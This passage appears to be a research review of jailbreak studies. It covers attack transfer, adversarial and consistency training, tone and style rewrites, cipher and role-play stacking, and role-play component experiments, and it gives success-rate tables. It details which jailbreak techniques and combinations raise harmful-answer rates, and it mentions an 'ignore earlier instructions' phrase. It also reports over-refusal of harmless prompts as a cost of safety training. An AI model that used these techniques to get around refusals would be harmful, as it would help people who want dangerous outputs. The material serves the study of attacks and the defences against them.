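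The most effective attacks on one model were rarely as effective on the others. Attacks found on one Anthropic or OpenAI model worked to some extent on the same company's other model, but the ten best attacks on Llama 3 70B did not carry over to the smaller Llama 3 8B. However, the top attacks on any of the six models worked well on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

Because attacks transfer weakly between models, an attacker must search again for each model, and a defender's list of attacks collected on one model may miss the ones that matter for another. The successful attacks also included near copies with very different success rates, so testing one version reveals little about similar ones. *LASH* (Nafi, Suya and colleagues, 2026) found that the most effective kind of attack still varied with the model and the type of harm.

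### Blocking attacks one by one

If a defender finds 1,000 of Huang's 7,220 sequences of two or three transformations and blocks each of them perfectly, an attacker who draws sequences at random wastes about 14% of the draws. A p of 7% falls to about 6%, and the chance of success within 25 draws falls from 84% to 79%. Five extra draws make up the difference. This example uses the simple formula, but even if difficulty varied, blocking a small share of the combinations would barely slow an attacker who can easily replace them.

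Defending against individual transformations is much more efficient than defending against each combination. If the defender could make ten of the twenty transformations useless in any combination, only 10 × 9 = 90 pairs and 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 triples would remain, or 11% of the original 7,220 sequences. The weakness of this approach is that attackers can add new transformations. The h4rm3l search produced attacks that used Morse code, Pig Latin and ROT13, although none of its starting examples did.

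A search is easier to notice than any one attack. Each round of h4rm3l tested up to 20 new attacks on five requests each, or up to 100 prompts. It took more than 60 rounds for the twenty best attacks on Claude 3 Sonnet to reach an average success rate above 80%, which could mean over 6,000 prompts. Anthropic noticed the repeated harmful output and put extra filters on the researchers' account. As a result, the final success rates for Claude, 82% for Haiku and 44% for Sonnet, are not comparable with those for the other models. Monitoring accounts can slow a search, but it does not help against an attack that someone else has already found and published.

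### Training on sampled combinations

Adversarial training is the standard way to train a model against attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as repeatedly searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and then training the model to behave correctly on them. An automated attack system can supply these inputs. The defender does not need to include every combination if what the model learns from a sample carries over to the rest.

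*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports an early large test of this approach. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions collected 16,854 jailbreak prompts from public records of chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each prompt, then sorted similar tactics into 5,688 groups. The average prompt contained about six tactics, so ordinary users had been combining techniques without automated search.

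The researchers then asked language models to rewrite plain harmful requests using between two and seven randomly chosen tactics. They paired each disguised request with a refusal written for the plain version. They also applied the same tactics to harmless requests and paired the results with helpful answers. The training data therefore included harmful and harmless requests, each in both plain and disguised form.

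They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on 300,000 general examples and 50,000 of each of the four kinds. The 5,688 groups form about 16.2 million pairs, and a prompt with seven tactics contains 21 pairs. If the sampling drew on all the groups, 50,000 disguised harmful requests with seven tactics each could cover at most 1.05 million pairs, or 6.5%, even if no pair appeared twice. Any protection against the other pairs had to come from generalisation.

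The table compares the result with a model trained on the original general data, which already contained some refusals, and with models trained on only some of the four kinds. The "Do Anything Now" prompts are a collection of jailbreaks written by people rather than by the system that made the training data. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the share of harmless prompts in jailbreak form that the model refused.

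| Safety data | New combined attacks from the same system | "Do Anything Now" prompts | Plain harmful requests | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 60.4% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 1.6% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 5.7% | 54.4% |

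Training on plain harmful requests alone made the model refuse them but gave it little protection against disguised ones, as Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization predicts. Conversely, a model trained only on disguised requests still answered 20.8% of plain harmful ones.

Training on all four kinds of data stopped almost all new combined attacks produced by the same system as the training examples. It also cut the success rate of prompts from outside that system by nearly three quarters, which shows real generalisation, but about one in seven of those prompts still worked.

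A comparison within the study also favours sampling over collecting known attacks. The researchers trained another model on public safety data, including data from the "Do Anything Now" source, and prompts from that source still succeeded 27.3% of the time. But the public data differed in other ways, and the researchers suspect that the quality of its replies was part of the problem.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

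In the last row of the table, a model trained only on harmful examples refused almost every new combined attack, but it also refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written in the same style. It had apparently learned to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse. Adding disguised harmless examples to the training data cut these refusals to 1.6%. It also seems to have made the model safer, since the outside prompts succeeded 14.0% of the time with these examples and 36.7% without them. This may be because the model could no longer rely on the style of the training prompts and had to base its refusals on the request.

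The full mixture had little effect on the model's other abilities. It scored slightly lower than a model trained on the general data without refusals on one instruction-following test, and higher on another. The amount of safety data had a clearer effect. Even 2,000 safety examples helped a lot, but in a smaller experiment with 150,000 general examples, it took up to 60,000 safety examples for the model to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless test prompts properly.

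Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used far fewer examples on a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They began with harmful requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak, such as role play, added text or a long list of harmless requests. They recorded the model's refusal of the plain request and trained the model to give the same reply to the wrapped version. Between 830 and 1,330 examples were enough, depending on the model. On the ClearHarm set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

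This training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Averaged over two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, it answered only 75.5%. When the model was instead trained so that its activations on the wrapped request matched those on the plain one, it answered 88.3%, but the average attack success rate was 38.1%, compared with 5.7% for training on replies. Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would reduce the unnecessary refusals. The results in *WildTeaming at Scale* suggest that they are right, though those results come from a smaller and older model.

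### Will the next attack be new?

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (October 2025) treats new attacks as recombinations of known skills. If that is right, a defender needs to cover the skills and a varied sample of their combinations, which is a much smaller task than covering every attack. The h4rm3l search offers some support, since it did much better with known techniques as building blocks. The idea would fail if attackers regularly found new skills.

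Testing whether the training carries over to new kinds of attack requires kinds that were not used in training, and many tests are less demanding. Irpan and colleagues tested on a mixture of jailbreaks that the model had and had not seen in training, so their average does not show how well the model resisted the unseen ones. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports on a related method, with training on 100 harmful requests and their jailbroken versions and testing on 100 other requests in the same format. This measures whether the training carries over to new requests, but not to new kinds of attack.

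Another approach is to keep the attacker learning during training. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the defending model trains against an attacking model that tries to discover new jailbreak strategies. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI did this on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red*. They argue that models quickly overfit to a fixed collection of attacks and remain vulnerable to an attacker that adapts. Their attacking model earns a reward when it makes a defending model fail, and the defending model earns one when it resists and finishes its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks.

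The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against only one defender. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses, which made its attacks more varied. In smaller experiments, defenders that trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those that trained against a fixed one.

The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the resulting attacks and tested it on material they had kept out of training. This included the stronger half of one set of attacks, whose weaker half they had used in training, and all software tasks with tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case. These figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file to take control of a model, so they do not measure how well the model refuses harmful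 requests.

Wallace and colleagues also trained their attacker on jailbreaks aimed at refusals, but they excluded attacks that did not resemble plausible user conversations and attacks that already contained the harmful content and only asked the model to translate or reformat it. These rules keep the training close to realistic misuse, but the first probably excludes most stacked ciphers of the kind Huang generated.

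## Style and format without disguise: two experiments of 2025

Two studies from 2025 changed the tone of harmful requests or the format of the reply, but kept the requests fully readable and used no ciphers or invented roles. In both, models answered requests that they had refused in a plainer form. It is less clear how much of this comes from style itself, because one study gave the reworded requests more attempts than the originals, and in both the new wording may also have changed what a request meant.

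### Eleven tones and sixteen models

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, sampled 512 harmful requests from three public datasets and put each into eleven tones, including polite, curious, fearful, compassionate, sad and threatening. In one version, they pasted the original request into a fixed template for each tone. A fearful template might turn the bread question into "I'm nervous about asking, but I hope you can help: how do I bake bread?" In the other version, GPT-4.1 rewrote the whole request to produce more natural wording, such as "I keep worrying I'll ruin the loaf. How does anyone bake bread?"

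The templates keep the request word for word. Panda and Rai told GPT-4.1 to preserve the meaning in its rewrites, but they report no separate check that it did. They also used GPT-4.1 to judge the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of the 400 replies that people checked.

The table gives success rates on the 200 HarmBench requests for six of the sixteen models, all from 2025 or earlier.

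| Model | Unchanged | Templates | Rewrites | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 62.0% | 64.5% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5% | 23.5% | 63.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 35.5% | 45.5% | 74.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 11.5% | 28.0% | 11.5% |
| Grok 4 | 14.0% | 30.5% | 28.5% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 16 | 10.4% | 19.8% | 36.1% | 11.0% |

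The largest increase, 57.5 percentage points, was on Llama 3.2 3B. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Qwen2.5 72B barely changed, but Llama 3.3 70B went from 10.5% to 63.0%. Rewrites beat templates in 39 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset. Panda and Rai suggest that natural rewrites look more like the ordinary text models learn from. Rewrites may also work better because they can replace alarming words, which templates can't do.

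The judge assessed only whether a reply was harmful, offensive or biased, so a reply could count as a success without being useful. In one published success, the reply to a question about spreading a virus was that it passes through coughs and handshakes.

### Eleven attempts against one

Panda and Rai also give a success rate for each tone, averaged over the models. The highest on HarmBench is 13.8%, for curiosity, far below the table's 36.1% for rewrites and also below its 19.8% for templates. This is probably because a request counts as broken in the table if any one of its eleven versions works. The unchanged request had only one attempt.

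When each version gets one attempt, the effect nearly disappears. Requests in a curious or fearful tone each succeeded about 3 percentage points more often than unchanged requests. The average success rate over all eleven tones was 7.4%, lower than the 10.4% for unchanged requests, and requests in a threatening tone succeeded only 2.8% of the time.

Tone changed which requests the models answered. Fearful versions succeeded for 13.2% of requests and plain versions for 10.4%, but only 3.5% of requests succeeded in both forms. The fearful tone therefore gained 9.7% of the requests and lost about 7%. An attacker who tries all eleven tones needs only one to work, so they can ignore the losses, much as Huang's attacker did with random compositions. The study would have needed eleven neutral paraphrases of each request to show whether emotion matters or any rewording would work as well.

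As a defence, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite each incoming request in a neutral tone before it reached the target model. On HarmBench this brought the average success rate down to 11.0%, about the same as for the unchanged requests. They take the drop as evidence that tone causes the rise. Results on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreak prompts that users had shared, weaken that evidence. The unchanged prompts succeeded 32.1% of the time on average and the neutralised ones 5.7%. Removing the added tone can't push the rate below that of the unchanged prompts, so the rewriting must have removed something else too, probably jailbreak framing in the original prompts, which makes it a better defence. Panda and Rai did not test what neutralising does to harmless requests, or how an attacker might adapt to it.

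### Style patterns already in the benchmarks

Even the "plain" requests in standard test sets have a style. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, split such requests into a style pattern and a core intent. In "Create a list of ways to bake bread", the pattern is "Create a list of" and the intent is "ways to bake bread". They define ASR inflation as the rise in attack success that the pattern causes:

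inflation = ASR(pattern + intent) − ASR(intent alone)

They call it inflation because they think published success rates overstate how often models comply with the harmful intent itself. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that the same benchmarks understate compliance, because their requests are full of alarming phrases that trigger refusals. Both effects could occur in the same request, caused by different words.

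Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the intent from 2,134 requests in seven benchmarks, allowing it only words from the original. A second model checked that the extracts kept the meaning, and the researchers reviewed 100 examples themselves. Of 36 models, 32 had a higher attack success rate on the full requests than on the extracted intents. The increase was largest for Mistral's models, while Llama and Gemma models showed little increase or even a decrease. Neither model size nor release date made a significant difference.

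The baseline is the weak point. "Ways to bake bread" is a phrase rather than a request, and a model may respond with general text that a judge rates as harmless. The extraction also sometimes removed more than style. For example, it kept the testing but dropped the protocol from a request for a protocol to test a drug on patients without their consent. It could also drop incriminating phrases such as "without getting caught", which would make the bare intent look more innocent and reduce the measured inflation.

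In a smaller experiment, the researchers hand-picked 50 intents and added six styles to each. The average success rate over the 36 models rose by 28.7 points for Shakespearean English, 13.4 for a news story, 10.2 for a poem, 5.1 for a legal document, 3.5 for a code function and 1.5 for a list. Ordinary formatting on its own did little on average. The large effects came from styles that also ask for a different kind of text, but a poem or news story about a crime does not necessarily help anyone commit it.

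### How fine-tuning on one style weakens refusal

Xiao and colleagues suspected that models learn to associate a style with harmless requests. If every training example that begins "Create a list" is followed by a helpful answer, the model becomes more likely to begin its answer helpfully whenever a request starts with that phrase, even if the request is harmful.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless examples in one style at a time and measured the attack success rate in six styles. The rate rose after every kind of fine-tuning, most sharply when the test style matched the training style. Mixing in examples without a style pattern reduced the effect. Harmful requests that asked for a list in other words also succeeded more often, so the model had not simply memorised an opening phrase. The rise was much smaller for requests that shared the wording but did not ask for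 a list.

Ordinary training data also provides some evidence. In the public instruction data for the OLMo models, style patterns that caused inflation were more common than those that did not.

The proposed defence, SafeStyle, adds 50 harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data, written in the same style as the rest. The next table shows how many percentage points the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B changed after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples in one style, with test requests in that same style.

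| Fine-tuning style | No safety examples | Safety examples in their original styles | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code function | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching the style made a large difference for poems and legal documents and almost none for lists. Across three models, six styles and two public datasets, SafeStyle had the lowest attack success rate in 23 of 24 comparisons with other defences. Its advantage was small on the public datasets, which already contain many styles. On Dolly-15K, for example, Llama's attack success rate fell by 4.5 points with SafeStyle and by 3.7 with ordinary safety examples.

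The models remained about as helpful as under the other defences, but the study did not measure how often they refused harmless requests that sound harmful. The thousands of harmless examples in the same style should at least keep a model from refusing a request just because of its style. Models in *WildTeaming at Scale* did this when their training data contained only harmful examples.

SafeStyle helps a developer who is fine-tuning a model and knows the style of the training data, but it offers little extra protection against an attacker who picks another style. After fine-tuning on legal documents, the average attack success rate over all six styles fell by 1.5 points with SafeStyle and by 0.9 points with ordinary safety examples.

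### Does a rewrite keep the same intent?

A change of tone can give a model real information about the person asking. Someone who sounds worried when asking how a scam works may want to avoid one. Suppose that half the people who ask a certain question mean harm, and that a worried tone is three times as common among the others. Then only a quarter of the worried askers mean harm:

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.25

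A model that answers worried people more often may therefore be acting sensibly. But attackers can fake any tone, so a worried tone becomes less informative once they know that it works. Some answers are also dangerous whoever receives them, and for those the asker's apparent motive should make little difference.

Researchers disagree about whether such rewrites preserve intent. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, changed only the grammar of requests, such as turning a command into a question or a conditional, and treat the intent as unchanged. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, call similar small rewordings "intent shifts". They found that four models interpreted 94% to 99% of the reworded requests as general knowledge questions, although the models had recognised almost all the originals as harmful. Ding and colleagues treat this as the models'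 mistake, but a person who saw only the reworded version might well read it the same way.

An innocent explanation for a request can make a model less willing to comply. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models refused more often when the prompt attributed the request to a lawyer or a supreme court. This suggests that at least some models respond to words associated with refusal rather than to the asker's likely purpose.

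*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) includes a kind of check that Panda and Rai left out. After the rewriting, models still recognised at least 94% of the requests as misconduct. Turning a request for help into a question about whether the action is acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88%. But recognising the misconduct does not show that the intent is the same, since asking for help and asking for an opinion are different requests.

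### What a clean control would look like

A well-controlled experiment would keep the harmful request word for word, or have people who don't know the purpose of the study confirm that both versions ask for the same thing. It would compare each style with neutral paraphrases of similar length and give every version the same number of attempts. It would also apply the same styles to harmless requests, to find out whether a style makes a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more willing to answer everything.

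In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) met the first condition by adding one fixed sentence of pressure to otherwise unchanged requests. They found that fine-tuning a model on flattering, overly agreeable answers substantially weakened its refusals under that pressure.

The experiment by Klerings and colleagues meets more of the conditions. They put 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related subjects into eight grammatical forms, and tried each harmful version ten times on each of 16 open models. The conditional ("If someone wanted to bake bread, how would they do it?") was the most successful form on every model, so luck can't explain the result. Its success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than the command's, and repetition can't explain this difference because both forms had ten attempts.

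On Gemma 2 2B, changing commands to conditionals raised the number of harmful requests answered from 0 to 24 out of 100, and the number of harmless ones from 75 to 92. The model had become more willing to answer in general, which the success rate on harmful requests alone could not show. However, a conditional sounds more hypothetical than a command, so the experiment does not fully settle the question of intent.

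A training experiment gives more direct evidence that the models' training data causes this weakness. Klerings and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B only on refusals of commands, and harmful conditionals succeeded against it 85% of the time. When the refusals covered all the grammatical forms, the rate fell to 8%. However, the success rate for commands rose from 0% to 23%, perhaps because the training data now had fewer examples of refused commands.

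### Style as one layer of a combined attack

A change of style is easy to add to a combined attack. The model doesn't have to decode anything, so a change of style is less likely than a cipher to make the answer worse. It also gives a text filter no obvious sign of an attack, since a filter can't block every polite message or every request for a list. A request can use one of Panda and Rai's eleven tones or none, and one of Xiao and colleagues' six formats or none, which gives 12 × 7 = 84 versions, all of them readable.

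Harmful words may still reveal a restyled request, but research on poetry suggests that restyling often removes them too. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewriting requests as poems weakened refusal in every model family it covered. To find out why, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, added and removed poetic devices one at a time in requests to Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of prose requests and 46.9% of poetic ones. Adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, in all seven cases because making the rhyme had meant replacing an alarming word. No single device explained the poems' success. The researchers attribute it to many small irregularities together, which would make a poem a combined attack in itself.

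Newer models are also vulnerable to such mixtures. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, tested 31 models from 11 companies, which answered 3.84% of plain harmful requests. When the researchers rewrote the requests in literary or scholarly styles, the models answered between 37% and 65%, depending on the style. Each rewrite also hid the goal inside another task, such as interpreting a text, so these rates measure the combined effect of style and concealment.

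## When stacking helps and when it cancels out: two experiments of 2026

The success rate of a whole mixture, such as Galisai and colleagues' literary rewrites, doesn't show what each part contributes. Two studies from spring 2026 compared combined attacks with their parts, and their results seem to conflict. In April, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, by Shida, Imai and Kansa of Aladdin Security, reported that combining three elements raised the success rate against one model from 14.3% to 71.4%. In May, *Compositional Jailbreaking*, by Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, tested every ordered pair of twelve transformations on three models. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the pairs kept both transformations intact and worked better than either one alone.

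### Three elements against gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model with public weights, to reason about safety before it answers and to prioritize a developer's instructions over a user's. Shida and colleagues combined three elements that they describe as weak by themselves: a format that sets contrasting material side by side, an expert role, and a demand that the model rate its own answer. They wrote ten prompts for each of seven harm categories, such as fraud and malware, and judged the replies with automated scoring and human review.

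| Elements in the prompt | Successful categories | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast format | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Contrast format and expert role | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Expert role and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Contrast format and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The success rates in the table almost certainly count categories, although the study defines them as the share of replies with harmful content, which would be out of 70. Every rate is a multiple of one seventh and matches the number of successful categories. The paper does not state how many of the ten prompts in a category had to work. If one was enough, the rise from one successful category to five could reflect only four more successful prompts.

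Seven categories is also a very small sample. If the combination made no difference and four categories changed their result by chance, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight.

The table also doesn't show that the elements reinforce one another, because it gives a result for only one element on its own. Every row with the self-rating has more successful categories than every row without it. But the published figures don't show whether the self-rating alone would have succeeded in five categories, in which case combining it with the contrast format added nothing, or in none, in which case the two together achieved something that neither could separately.

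Shida and colleagues also plot success against the number of elements and describe a rising trend. The trend stops at two elements, since adding the expert role to the best pair left the number of successes at five.

### The overload hypothesis

Shida and colleagues explain their result by proposing that reading the instructions, tracking the context, judging safety and writing the reply all draw on the same limited capacity, so a prompt with enough demanding tasks leaves too little for judging safety. The tasks have to be compatible, because if a user's instruction contradicted the developer's, the model could fall back on its training about whose instructions come first. A request to play an expert, use a certain format and rate the result contains no such contradiction.

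Wei and colleagues' two explanations also fit the results. A strict format and a compulsory self-rating leave little room for a refusal, which is a case of competing objectives. The combination may also be unlike anything in the safety training, which would be mismatched generalization. Shida and colleagues say their result supports both mismatched generalization and overload, but the two ideas predict different outcomes. If unfamiliarity is the cause, a combination that is unusual but easy to follow should work. If overload is the cause, that combination should fail and a hard but familiar set of tasks should work.

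*Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) provides some outside evidence for overload. It compared short, single-goal prompts with long, multi-part ones and found that refusals fell from 21.5% to 4.0% in one reasoning model and from 29.2% to 0.6% in a larger one. However, the harmful request also makes up a smaller part of a long prompt with many goals, and this could explain the drop instead. A lower refusal rate also doesn't show that the answers were harmful or useful.

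Experiments with models that read images come closer to separating these causes. *StructBreak* (2026) describes an attack that puts a request into a complicated diagram and includes a control that showed the model irrelevant photographs instead. The photographs did not cause jailbreaks and often made refusals stricter, so distraction alone can't explain the attack. But a complicated diagram is harder to read and less familiar than a photograph, so the control does not rule out mismatched generalization.

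*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) found that models answered more harmful requests when the text in an image was blurred, distorted or partly covered. The words stayed the same, so persuasive framing can't be the cause. The paper proposes having the model transcribe the text first and judge its safety in a separate step. If the cause is overload from doing both tasks at once, separating them should restore refusals. It might also restore them if the cause is the text's unfamiliar appearance, since the model would then be judging ordinary text.

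Shida and colleagues suggest a simpler defence, flagging unusually complex inputs for extra checks, but they did not test it. Many harmless requests from programmers, lawyers and researchers are also long and have several parts, so the false-positive rate could be high. The filter would also miss attacks that only change the tone of a request.

### Completeness and validity

Bugnot and colleagues asked, more generally, what happens when an attacker with no special skill applies one known technique and then another. Their twelve transformations include translation, paraphrase, encryption, scrambled spelling, role play, a fictional story, false claims and invented examples of earlier answers. A language model carried out each one by rewriting the text it received. Applying all 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs to 520 harmful requests gives 68,640 combined prompts for each target model.

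The targets were DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, all old by 2026. Bugnot and colleagues chose older models because newer ones might have blocked the weaker attacks so uniformly that they left no differences to measure.

A pair had to pass two tests. The first is completeness, which requires that both changes survive in the final prompt. Write p for that prompt, and let t₁(p) and t₂(p) be true if p still shows the first and the second transformation. Then

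complete(p) = t₁(p) and t₂(p)

A prompt that has lost one of its changes is an ordinary single attack. The second test is validity, which requires the pair to beat both of its parts:

ASR(f₂ after f₁) > max(ASR(f₁), ASR(f₂))

Suppose a fictional story works on 60% of requests, a false claim on 15%, and the two together on 45%. The pair works three times as often as the false claim alone, but it fails the test because the story alone works more often than the pair.

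A reply counted as a success only if one classifier judged it unsafe and another judged that it fulfilled the original request. Other classifiers checked whether each transformation was still present. These checks were right 91.7% of the time on average on 266 prompts the researchers labelled by hand. Completeness depends on two checks, which would both be right about 84% of the time if their errors were independent.

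### How one transformation erases another

The question about bread shows how combining two changes can leave only one. ROT13 encrypts "How do I bake bread?" as "Ubj qb V onxr oernq?" If a model then has to paraphrase the result, it can decode the text and reword it as "What's the way to make a loaf?", which removes the encryption. Or it can leave the text as it is, in which case there is no paraphrase.

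If the paraphrase comes first instead, both transformations survive. The paraphrase gives "What's the way to make a loaf?", and ROT13 turns this into "Jung'f gur jnl gb znxr n ybns?"

Bugnot and colleagues found this pattern across their pairs. When scrambled spelling came first, most pairs had no complete prompts, because the next rewrite either corrected the spelling or could not work with the text. Encryption followed by paraphrase also failed to preserve both changes. Transformations that add an argument or a claim in ordinary language survived much more often. False claims, for example, survived together with the other change in about 420 of 520 prompts on average. Huang's ciphers could not erase each other because each was a fixed rule with an exact inverse. A language model that rewrites text follows no such rule and can discard anything it treats as noise.

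Two changes can also both remain intact in a prompt without helping the attack. When an order to ignore earlier instructions was paired with scrambled spelling, translation, encryption or paraphrase, both changes were intact in an average of 338 of 520 prompts, but the target models gave harmful answers to only 0.76% of them.

An encoding can undo an attack that would have worked without it. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack that teaches a model a made-up letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They varied the number of letters the code changed and the number of examples. On Mistral 7B, a small open model, the attack succeeded most often, 81% of the time, when the "code" left all 26 letters unchanged. When the code changed eight letters, the attack succeeded at most 23% of the time in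 any setting. Apparently the teaching examples helped the attack, while the code mostly stopped the model from understanding the request.

### One strong transformation behind most gains

Most of Bugnot and colleagues' transformations were weak when used alone, but the fictional story was far stronger than the rest.

| Single transformation | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
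| Fictional story | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Best of the other eleven | 16.3% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
| Average of the other eleven | 7.3% | 9.8% | 3.4% |

Adding a fictional story after a weak transformation raised the success rate well above that of the weak transformation alone. But these pairs consistently did worse than the story alone, and generally did worse still when the story came first. Comparing the pairs only with their weaker part would have suggested a strong combined effect, even though the weak transformation made the story less effective.

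To avoid drawing conclusions from a handful of prompts, Bugnot and colleagues removed pairs whose number of complete prompts fell below the model's median, which was 134 of 520 on DeepSeek. This removed about half of the pairs, so the share that passed could not be much above 50%. Between 5% and 14% passed, or about 7 to 18 pairs per model.

The study reports no significance test, so some of these few pairs may have passed by chance. A small measured gain is weak evidence of a real one, because with 134 complete prompts and a true success rate of 10%, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. If every pair worked exactly as well as its better part, sampling error would put about half of them slightly ahead. Half of the pairs had already been removed, so about a quarter of all 132 would pass. The real share was much lower, which suggests that the typical pair was worse than its better part.

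The comparison is also uneven because a pair's success rate covers only its complete prompts, while the rates of its parts cover all 520 requests. Suppose half the requests are easy, and a transformation works on 20% of those and on none of the hard ones. Its success rate is 10%. If a second transformation has no effect on the target model but produces complete prompts only for the easy requests, the pair scores 20% and passes. The bias could equally hide a real gain. Calculating all three rates on the same requests would remove it.

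No pair improved on its parts for all three models. Bugnot and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on how each model was trained, but finding no such pair would be likely even if the passes were random. If 14% of the pairs passed on each model and the results were unrelated across models, the expected number passing on all three would be 132 × 0.14³, or about 0.4. Several pairs that ended with invented examples of earlier answers passed on both DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not on GPT-4 Turbo, which hints that the first two models share a weakness.

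A valid pair can still succeed less often than trying its two transformations separately. If the transformations work independently on 10% and 15% of requests, at least one of them works on 23.5%, so a pair that succeeds on 18% is valid but does worse than the separate attempts.

### Chosen combinations and blind chains

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Shida and colleagues picked three elements that fit into one prompt, and their headline figure is their best result. Bugnot and colleagues applied every transformation to the output of every other, whether or not the result made sense, and counted how often this helped. A few combinations can work well even if most pairs don't help.

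How much the choice of figure matters is clear from the letter-code attack on Mistral 7B. Its best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, but the average over all 36 settings was 15.9%. Every one of the 100 test requests got a harmful answer under at least one setting. Maple and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the result for every version of an attack, with the best, the average and the share of requests that at least one version breaks. They summarise the gap between the best and the average as

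(best − average)/best

which is 0 if all versions work equally well and close to 1 if only one works. For this attack it is (81 − 15.9)/81 ≈ 0.80. The share that at least one version breaks needs a comparison too, because 36 versions also give the attacker 36 attempts.

Real attackers choose which techniques to combine. Giarrusso and colleagues found that most of the human jailbreak attempts they labelled used several techniques, and people can see when one change has ruined another. Timm and colleagues, who allowed only one encoding per prompt, compared combinations chosen by an expert with combinations a program drew at random. The expert's choices produced roughly ten times as many jailbreaks that worked on most requests in a harm domain. Some of the techniques the expert left out had no effect or a slightly negative one. Selection probably also explains part of why the h4rm3l search got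 better results with longer attacks.

### What a decisive experiment would control

To find out whether techniques reinforce one another, researchers need the same controls as in an experiment on style, including equal numbers of attempts and matching harmless requests. They also have to test each technique alone and in every combination, make sure that adding one doesn't change the others, and score refusals and harmful answers separately.

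Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) meet most of these conditions in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and the reply. Including or omitting each part gives 2³ = 8 versions, from the bare request to the full prompt. The wording of the request and of each included part stayed the same, so no part could erase another. The next table gives average results for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 457 harmful requests. Replies that were neither refusals nor harmful answers make up the rest.

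| Parts added to the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

By these figures, the parts reinforce one another. Used alone, the three parts got harmful answers to 17.7%, 19.3% and 26.4% of the requests. Even if these were all different requests, an attacker who tried each part separately would succeed on only 63.4%. The full prompt succeeded on 80.2%, so on average at least 16.8% of the requests got a harmful answer from the full prompt but not from any part alone. Wei and colleagues' results for Claude v1.3 showed the same thing, but with only 32 requests.

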